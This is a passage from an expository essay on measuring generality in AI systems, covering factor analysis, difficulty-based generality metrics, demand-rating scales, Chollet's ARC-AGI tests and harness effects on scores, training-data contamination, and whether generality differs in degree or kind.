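Correlations describe a population of systems, not individual ones. Krakauer does give each model a "G-score", its position on the first component rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Llama 2 70B Chat gets 0, GPT-4 gets 58 and o1-preview gets 100. But the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so the G-score is close to an ordinary average of the standardised scores and measures how well a model does overall, not how evenly its abilities are spread. On four equally weighted tests, a model one standard deviation above average on all of them gets the same G-score as a model three above on two of them and one below on the others.

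A strong general factor can also appear when every model is narrow. Suppose each model's score for robot control is one-tenth of its score for writing, so a model that scores 90 for writing scores 9 for robot control, and one that scores 50 scores 5. The correlation between the two scores is 1, even though no model can control a robot well enough to be useful.

A task that every model fails completely adds nothing to a factor analysis, because its scores don't vary and so can't correlate with scores on other tasks. In the test with the simulated humanoid, no model got any laundry into the washing machine, so including that result would leave the general factor unchanged. Likewise, if every model did every task perfectly, there would be no general factor, even though each model could do everything on the list.

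## Measuring even performance across levels of difficulty

A pocket calculator fails at any multiplication too long for its display, yet people still think of it as general at multiplication. They would not say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) use this comparison in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* to argue that generality depends on whether a system fails at easy tasks or hard ones. A system that does all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones is probably general within its limits, while one that fails some of the easy tasks has probably specialised.

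In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. By their measure, a weak system can be perfectly general if it succeeds at every task up to its limit of difficulty, while a strong one can be very uneven. Generality in this sense can belong to a single system, unlike the general factor, which exists only in a population.

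The variance of a system's scores across tasks is not a good measure of generality, because it ignores differences in difficulty. In one example from the 2021 paper, two systems both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first has nearly equal scores (a variance of 0.016) and the second has very unequal ones (0.203), so the first is more general by this measure. But the second does consistently well on the easy questions and fails the hard ones, while the first is equally unreliable at every difficulty and gets every question in one of the four subject areas wrong.

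### From a success curve to a number

The calculation needs a difficulty, *h*, for every task. The system's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h* is ψ(*h*), and plotting it against *h* gives the success curve. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

The area gives each level of difficulty the same weight, however many tasks it contains. If a system does as well on a hundred new easy questions as on the existing easy ones, adding them to the test doesn't change its measured capability. This solves part of the weighting problem with ordinary averages, but the mix of tasks within each level still affects the result.

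Generality also depends on where the successes lie, which the curve's first moment captures:

M = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

M is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. Spread and generality are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S

If a system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond, M is Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero. Any other curve with the same area has fewer easy successes and more hard ones, which raises both M and the spread.

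Suppose two systems are tested on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. The first solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond. Its capability is 5 and its M is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is unlimited. The second solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but its M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2.

Spread has the same units as difficulty, so relabelling the scale from 0 to 100 would cut the second system's generality to 0.02. To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a normalised version. If the scale ends at *q*, a system with a flat success curve has a squared spread of C = Ψ(*q* − Ψ). The largest possible squared spread is 2C, for a system that solves only the hardest tasks. Normalised generality is

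γ = ±√(|C − S²| / C)

with a plus sign if S² is below C and a minus sign if it is above. (The published formula leaves the sign under the root. Taking it outside gives the stated range of −1 to +1.) All four systems in this table have a capability of 5:

| Success curve on a scale of 0 to 10 | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing beyond | 0 | Unlimited | +1 |
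| Falls steadily from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 2.9 | 0.35 | +0.82 |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything beyond | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

Neither version is robust at the extremes. If a system solves 99% of tasks up to difficulty 5 instead of all of them, its spread rises from 0 to about 0.5, so its generality falls from unlimited to 2. The normalised version depends on where the scale stops. Suppose we add tasks with difficulties from 10 to 20, and the system that solved half the tasks at every level fails all the new ones. Its spread is still 5, but its normalised generality rises from 0 to 0.82.

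The measure is useful mainly because it helps a user predict what a system can do. If a perfectly general system can do one task, it can do every easier one. Of two such systems, the more capable can do everything the other can. But this holds only for the tasks in the test. A program that solves every chess puzzle up to a certain rating would score +1 on chess puzzles, as the cabinet of board-game programs might on board games. Evenness is therefore separate from breadth, and anyone who claims generality in this sense has to specify which tasks the claim covers.

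### Experiments with people and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 perceptual mazes, where the aim is to find a route that collects as many yellow dots as possible. A maze's difficulty depended on features such as its size and the density of the dots. Normalised generality averaged 0.31, and about 13% of people scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. The correlation between generality and capability was 0.03, so how evenly people performed was almost unrelated to how far they could get. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in the results, yet some individuals were very general.

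In the second test, 48 people and 12 programs had to supply the next letter or a missing one in letter series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions in the letters had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their method and failed simple ones that followed another pattern. MagicHaskeller, a system that writes programs from examples and was not designed for letter series, was close to the middle of the human range on both measures. Among the people, normalised generality averaged 0.45 and correlated with capability at 0.36.

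Psychologists have long debated whether the general factor is weaker among more able people. Neither test shows a similar fall in individual generality as capability rises. In a third test, on recognising distorted pictures of objects, the correlation between generality and capability was 0.92. However, this test covered only eight groups (humans, macaques and six neural networks) and a narrow range of difficulties, and the researchers suspect that the set-up itself produced the correlation.

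### Failures on easy questions

The strongest language models can now solve very difficult problems, especially in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how close their success rates are to 100% on easy questions. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. At least three of four people had to solve each original question, typically in about a minute. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

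Eighteen models attempted every question six times without tools. From these attempts, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it attempted each of the four questions in a family four times.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
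| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, although each got at least one answer right in every family. Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in sixteen counts as failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. Its actual figure is much higher because it makes most of its mistakes on a few questions that it almost always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed. Asking again can help only with the questions it sometimes failed.

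Failing one question was weak evidence that a model would fail close variants of it. In one family of four questions about spatial relationships, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants drew only 11 wrong answers in total. A tester who had used only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

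Visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers, and most were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge put the share of visual errors at 72%. Extra reasoning hardly helped with pictures. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its consistent success from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

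These results don't give the models' failure rates on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did, and nobody asked them to answer the same question repeatedly or to try the variants. The benchmark is good evidence that models still have gaps among tasks people find easy, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent.

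### Difficulty for people and for machines

The formula's results depend on how the tester orders the tasks by difficulty. Suppose a system solves tasks 6 to 10 on a ten-step scale and fails tasks 1 to 5, for a normalised generality of −1. Reversing the order gives +1 for the same successes and failures. A system that reasons well but sees poorly will look erratic if the tester rates counting mugs as easy and logic as hard, and perfectly regular if those ratings are reversed.

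Kelly and colleagues found signs of such a reversal. On their 315 candidate questions, people scored lowest in mathematics and rule-following (76%) and highest in vision (84%). On the final questions, models averaged 98% and 83% in the same two categories. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was hardest for people and almost always easy for models, while counting objects was the reverse.

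The selection of questions probably exaggerates this, since each candidate was a question that at least one model had already got wrong. The two orders agree better within one kind of work, such as METR's software tasks, but a test of generality has to mix kinds of work.

One alternative is to call a task hard if few machines can do it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo did this with video games, using a statistical method that estimates the games' difficulty and the programs' ability together. But these difficulty estimates change whenever the set of programs changes. They can also hide a weakness that all the programs share. If no current model can load a dishwasher, that task is rated very hard, and failing at it no longer counts against any model's generality.

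Difficulty can also be measured by a property of the task itself, as it was for the mazes, but there is often more than one reasonable choice. The 2021 study scored 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species by their measurements. It rated each flower's difficulty first by how many of the most similar flowers belonged to another species, and then by how many yes-or-no conditions it took to classify the flower. By the first measure, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a kind of decision tree. By the second, the most capable was a linear discriminant and the most general was a support vector machine, both of which are statistical methods. More capable programs tended to be less general by the first measure but not by the second.

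#### Difficulty in bits

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes a measure that could apply to any problem of finding the pattern behind some data. It builds on the C-Test, which graded letter series by their shortest programs, but uses a small language model as the computer and hints in ordinary English as the programs. If *x* is the part of a sequence that the test-taker sees, the difficulty is the smallest value of

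*c*(*p* | *x*) + log₂ τ

over all hints *p* that lead the model to the right continuation. Here *c* is the information in the hint, in bits, given what the model has already seen, and τ is the number of tokens the model processes. A hint that the model considers a one-in-a-million choice of words costs about 20 bits. If the model then needs 1,024 tokens to work out the answer, the total is 30.

One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O and lists the first letter of each chemical element's symbol. A plain computer would need a long program to produce it, but a language model needs only a short hint because its training already covered the elements. The test-maker starts from the pattern and so can grade a problem's difficulty before any model can solve it.

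With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 51 sequences passed all the checks. Across twelve other models, difficulty correlated with success at −0.79. The fitted success curve of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below one-third at 190 bits, and the hardest sequence was rated at 380. The correlation is impressive for a measure that doesn't use the test-takers' results, but the measure covers only sequences, written in English and mostly about Western culture. It also depends on the choice of reference model, as Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the choice of reference machine. The smaller Qwen3-8B could confirm only 32 sequences and rated many of them as harder. Still, a model trained on human writing is a less arbitrary choice than most.

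### Rating what a task demands

A single difficulty score may be the wrong goal if tasks are hard for different reasons. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a written description and three example tasks for every level.

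In a classic psychology puzzle, the solver must say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A syllogism about overlapping groups might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. The two could be equally difficult on a single scale, even though a model might easily solve one and fail the other.

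GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Agreement between its ratings and those that five people settled on after discussion averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Zhou and colleagues then drew a success curve for each of 15 models on each scale. To keep other demands from distorting a curve, they counted a question at a given level only if none of its other demands was rated higher.

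The area under the curve is the model's ability on that scale, which is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used to plot that curve. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, the model's average score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

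The ratings can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* version of the paper, discuss a small DeepSeek model that scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, both mathematical reasoning benchmarks. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical GSM8K questions demand levels of 2 or less on these scales, while those in OlymMATH Hard demand about 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, which requires less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge.

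#### Predicting success on new tasks

If the scales only described what people find hard, they would poorly predict what models get wrong. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each model, using only each question's 18 ratings and how hard its answer is to guess. They compared these predictors with a Llama model they trained on the full text of the questions.

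They used AUROC to measure how well the predictors ranked questions. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings: AUROC | Demand ratings: calibration error | Llama on full text: AUROC | Llama on full text: calibration error |
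|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.08 |

On new tasks, the ratings are only slightly better at ranking questions, but their probabilities are much more accurate. Accurate probabilities help someone decide whether a model is reliable enough for a job, since a predicted 90% should mean about nine successes in ten. Once the ratings existed, training the simple predictor took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for the Llama predictor.

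On entirely new benchmarks, the AUROC from demand ratings fell to 0.75, with a calibration error of 0.04, and the Llama predictor lost much more accuracy. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one correct and one incorrect answer, the predictor using demand ratings ranks them the wrong way round one time in four. That is good enough to choose which of several models should get a question, but not to guarantee that a particular answer will be correct.

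The scales therefore capture much of what makes text questions hard for models as well as people. They do not put questions in a single order of difficulty, so they do not give a single figure for generality, though a tester could calculate a spread on each scale. The 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above, where newer models would need testing. The first version also rates only text and has no scale for visual perception, so testers cannot yet use it to rate how demanding it is to count the mugs without steam.

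## Measuring how well a system learns new tasks

The cabinet of board-game programs could have a perfect success curve on its hundred games and still be unable to learn another. If generality means the ability to learn new tasks, we have to test systems on games they haven't played and record how much help each system had beforehand.

### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known case for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge by hand or supplying more training data. A high score on that task therefore reveals little about how the system would handle a task nobody prepared it for.

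A strong human chess player must have learned the game using abilities that also work on other tasks, but a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. Chollet thinks that people who call the program intelligent are confusing the process of intelligence, which took place in the programmers, with its product, the program.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. The definition has four parts, which an unfamiliar card game can illustrate:

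- **Scope** is the set of tasks the measure covers, such as all card games or everything a person could learn.
- **Prior knowledge** is the share of the solution that the system has at the start, such as knowing what a suit is.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information it receives while learning. A practice hand that teaches it nothing doesn't count.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that the practice hands don't give away. It is zero if the best strategy for the practice hands also wins every later hand.

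For each task, the formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. It then averages the results over the scope, giving more weight to tasks the tester values more. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first starts with 0.1 of the solution and needs 0.2 in experience, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second needs only 0.1 in experience, but its designers built in 0.5 of the solution, so it scores 0.6/(0.5 + 0.1), or 1.

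Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the definition relies on the length of the shortest program, so nobody can compute it exactly. The tester still has to choose the scope and the weights.

Chollet also distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation is handling new cases of a familiar task, as when a program trained on photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it hasn't seen. Broad generalisation is coping with unforeseen situations across a wide category of tasks, as when a household robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, as people can. For a strict test, the task should be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, since developers who knew the task could have prepared the system for it.

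### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet's paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to delete every shape except the largest. The tasks use no words and assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside or outside one another. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

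Language models did badly at first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* records 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Programs written for the test did better. The winner of a 2020 contest reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's own examples. Late that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which OpenAI had trained on the public ARC tasks, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

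ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, so that a typical task took people five minutes instead of thirty seconds. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the new winner had scored 91.25%. By then, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third test, which replaces puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or how to win, and so has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

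The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people need *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as people on a level gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An AI that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very efficient play on the early levels can't make up for an unfinished one.

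The human figure for each level is the median among the people who completed it, so a score of 100% means matching typical successful players rather than the typical person. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation could include it if at least two finished every level. The Foundation bases its statement that people can solve 100% of the games on this rule. OpenAI estimated from the logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

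At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### One model, two scores

Scores rose suddenly in September with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, called the provider adapter. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after each move and carries forward only its visible replies. The provider adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

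| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort. With the standard harness, it did worse with a little hidden reasoning than with none, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

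With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once the strongest models have worked out a game's mechanics, they usually need about as many actions as people do. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win. Astra kept track of the mechanics in a shorthand it made up as it played, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". But it cost much more than human testers did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted.

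OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. Under the official harness, Sol had to work out each game again at every move and lost access to its oldest moves once the record grew too long.

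Later models show the same gap. Faisal gives scores for two of them under both set-ups. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't specify the harness but otherwise matches the adapter scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
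| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, so even the ranking depends on software outside the model. Comparing scores from different setups can make progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness.

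#### What the surrounding software adds

The 62.7% score with the standard harness and the 99.9% score with the adapter both describe a whole system, since the standard harness is software too. The standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down, under the same conditions for every developer. The adapter is closer to what customers use and to how people took the test, since the human testers could remember their earlier moves. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which seems right.

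A harness can also contain knowledge of the games, which is a bigger problem. Researchers built one after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a similarly large gain from software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. That result covers only the public games, which anyone can study. Whenever the first model scored below 80 on a game, the researchers also ran a second model and kept the better score.

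Chollet's formula helps separate these cases. Hand-written strategies for ARC games are prior knowledge, so they belong in the denominator and should lower the result for a given level of skill. Keeping a model's reasoning only lets the model use experience it has already had, without giving it any advance knowledge of the games.

Learning can take place outside the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts for each game. The underlying model does not change during play, so examining only its parameters would miss what the system learned. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with a single graphics card.

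#### What a perfect score leaves out

ARC Prize said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing changes until the player moves, whereas much of the real world has none of these features. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, on inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

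The scoring also covers only one part of Chollet's denominator. It counts the actions a system takes in a game, but not its training data or how long it computes between moves. Astra may learn a game in fewer moves than a person, but after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People also benefit from childhood learning and a long evolutionary history, so a full comparison would be hard. But action counts alone can't establish that Astra is the more efficient learner in Chollet's sense.

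### The case for measuring performance instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) object to the whole approach, arguing that tests like ARC are supposed to measure intelligence, which nobody has managed to define, and that the scores don't predict which models people will find useful. In their charts, models rank differently on ARC than on LMArena, where users choose between two models' answers. ARC scores also poorly predicted how well models answered questions, extracted names from text and wrote programs.

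This evidence is suggestive, though the main text gives no correlation coefficients and users' preferences are a loose measure of practical value. Results from 2026 support the general warning, since GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the games but succeeded on only about 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The games could still predict practical work if models that do better on one also do better on the other. Claude Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as GPT-6 Astra on the freelance projects. It also did better on the games with the standard harness, but slightly worse with the adapter. Two models are too few to settle the question, and a test on which the best models all score above 97% does little to distinguish them.

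#### Three assumptions

Dhar and colleagues find three assumptions behind tests of intelligence. Generality means that a system should do many tasks, stability means that a fixed set of tasks can represent them all, and realism means that a single underlying trait explains success. They think evaluation needs only generality, which they treat as performance in multitask learning. They measure it by a model's expected score on tasks drawn from a distribution Q. This is essentially Majumdar's definition without the resource limits.

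To show that the assumptions are independent, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it does well. The second trains a robot only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because, they say, no such quantity can capture what the three sports require. But the first robot had trained on polo, so polo was not a new task for it, and Dhar and colleagues assert the third engineer's failure without proving it. Chollet would compare how quickly each robot could learn a fourth sport.

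#### Testing the formal argument

Having defined generality as an average, Dhar and colleagues then argue that an average is not enough, because it hides whether a system fails easy tasks or hard ones. They turn to the measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed, 1/S, but their formula for the spread S is different:

S² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

Here ψ(*h*) is the success curve and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. Because the new formula measures distance from the system's own average, it doesn't distinguish success on easy tasks from success on hard ones. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, a system that solves everything up to 5 and nothing beyond has a generality of about 0.31, and so does a system that fails everything up to 5 and solves everything beyond. The original formula puts these two systems at opposite extremes. The new formula also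 gives about 3.5 to a system that solves everything up to 1 and nothing beyond, so a system's generality score can rise when it solves fewer tasks.

Their main theorem gives an error of roughly 1/√(*nm*) for the average estimated from *n* tasks with *m* questions each, which would be √*n* times smaller than with one task. An earlier step in the proof correctly includes two sources of error, one that shrinks with more questions and one that shrinks only with more tasks, but the final bound omits the second. Suppose a model answers every question correctly on half of all tasks and none on the rest. If a tester picks ten tasks at random, the typical error in the model's average is 0.5/√10, or about 0.16, whether each task has ten questions or a million. With a million questions per task, the theorem's rate would be about 0.0003.

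The √*n* improvement still holds, since the typical error with one task is 0.5. Testing on many tasks is therefore worthwhile, as Dhar and colleagues say. But the result requires the tester to draw tasks independently from Q, and nobody has a list of all tasks to draw from. The result also doesn't count against tests of learning.

The two positions mainly disagree about how much weight learning should get. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when a system only has to do the task as specified, and a tester could include "learn this unfamiliar game" among the tasks in Q. The average would then reward learning as well as existing skill. A company whose work never changes could reasonably give learning no weight, while one that regularly takes on unfamiliar work should give it a lot.

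### Why novelty is hard to certify

A test of learning has to use tasks that are new to the system. Developers train models on a large part of the public web and on much other data that they don't disclose, so an outside tester can rarely check whether a task is new.

Keeping the questions secret used to be a fairly good safeguard, since a model can't memorise answers it has never seen. It works less well once developers know the format, because they can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. A private puzzle will then probably resemble something in the training data, even if nobody has leaked it.

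The Foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a transcript from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The ARC files represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or said which number stood for which colour. This shows that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but not how much it raised the score.

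For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. It also devised a practical check that each game was new. If one program can solve two games and is at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. For two games whose separate solutions take 400 lines each, that means a joint program of 400 lines or fewer. The check works for comparing games in the Foundation's own collection, but no one can apply it to a developer's private training data.

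Astra's success came a little over five months after the Foundation published the format, and models from Google and Anthropic passed 97% within the next ten weeks. Better general reasoning could explain this, and so could training on imitations of the games. ARC Prize's list also shows why scores on a familiar format should not be read too broadly. Inkling 2 Small, a small model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Its developers may have trained it on grid puzzles and not on games, or the games may be harder.

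A task can be mostly familiar to a system even if it came out after the system's training data ended. OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol beating a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended, but the game is a sequel, and people had been writing about the first one for years. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner's experience wouldn't help with a task that had nothing in common with earlier ones. Novelty therefore comes in degrees. Chollet's measures of generalisation difficulty and prior knowledge try to capture this, but a tester can't estimate them well without knowing how the system was trained.

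One remedy is to control the training completely. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles and none of the hidden answers. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 test and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Setting aside language models and systems trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles, Vakde considers ARC still unsolved in terms of data efficiency. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. These scores are far below those of the large models, but it is much easier to measure how much training data produced them.

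## Whether the difference is one of degree or of kind

Nearly all the measures described so far give a number, which makes generality look like a matter of degree even if broad and narrow systems differ in kind. Similarly, a thermometer reads −1 °C in ice and 1 °C in water, but the readings alone don't show that one is solid and the other liquid. Before asking whether broad AI systems differ in kind from narrow ones, we need to decide what would count as such a difference.

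### Three tests

A broad system passes the property test if it has a property that no set of narrow systems, however large, could have. Doing every task on a list isn't enough, because someone could build a specialist for each task. Having a predictive model of the environment isn't enough either, because the world-model theorem applies to a collection of specialists as much as to a single agent.

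Under the jump test, the difference is one of kind if ability rises sharply at some point as breadth grows. Suppose a developer trains four systems on 10, 20, 40 and 80 kinds of task, then tests them on the same unfamiliar tasks. Success rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% would suggest a difference of degree. Rates of 5%, 6%, 7% and 70% would suggest that something changed between the last two systems. The developer would also have to check that the scoring had not created the jump. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake means failure, a gradual improvement in reliability on each step from 90% to 99% raises success on the whole task from 12% to 82%.

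A broad system passes the explanation test if its success on new tasks has a different explanation from a narrow system's. A collection of board-game programs gains a game because a programmer wrote another program. When a child learns a game from a page of rules, what the child did with the rules explains most of the success. Although the programs play better, the child differs in kind from the collection on this test.

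Even if generality failed all three tests, the word could still be useful. No particular minute separates day from night, but noon and midnight are clearly different, and drivers have to switch their headlights on at some point in between. The European Commission similarly had to set its threshold somewhere, and chose 10²³ training operations. A model just above that threshold need not differ much from one just below.

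### The case for degree

In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that the concept is meaningful but that generality "isn't all-or-nothing". Deep Blue could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, were more general because they also worked very well on chess and Atari games, but they could not drive to a shop and buy milk. People are far more general than either, but they can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs.

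People are also far more general than chimpanzees, and this comparison can support either side. The two species descend from a common ancestor through many small changes, and human brains are only about three times as large, which suggests a difference of degree. But only humans have built spacecraft, which suggests a difference of kind. The comparison alone doesn't show whether small changes crossed a threshold or human culture multiplied a modest advantage over thousands of generations.

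Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a formal theory of generality. They suggest judging a mind by how much it learns rather than how much it knows, and illustrate this with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. If the town has 50 places worth visiting, Alice would have to memorise 50 × 49 = 2,450 routes to get from any of them to any other, while Beth needs only the map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never visited and find a way round a traffic jam.

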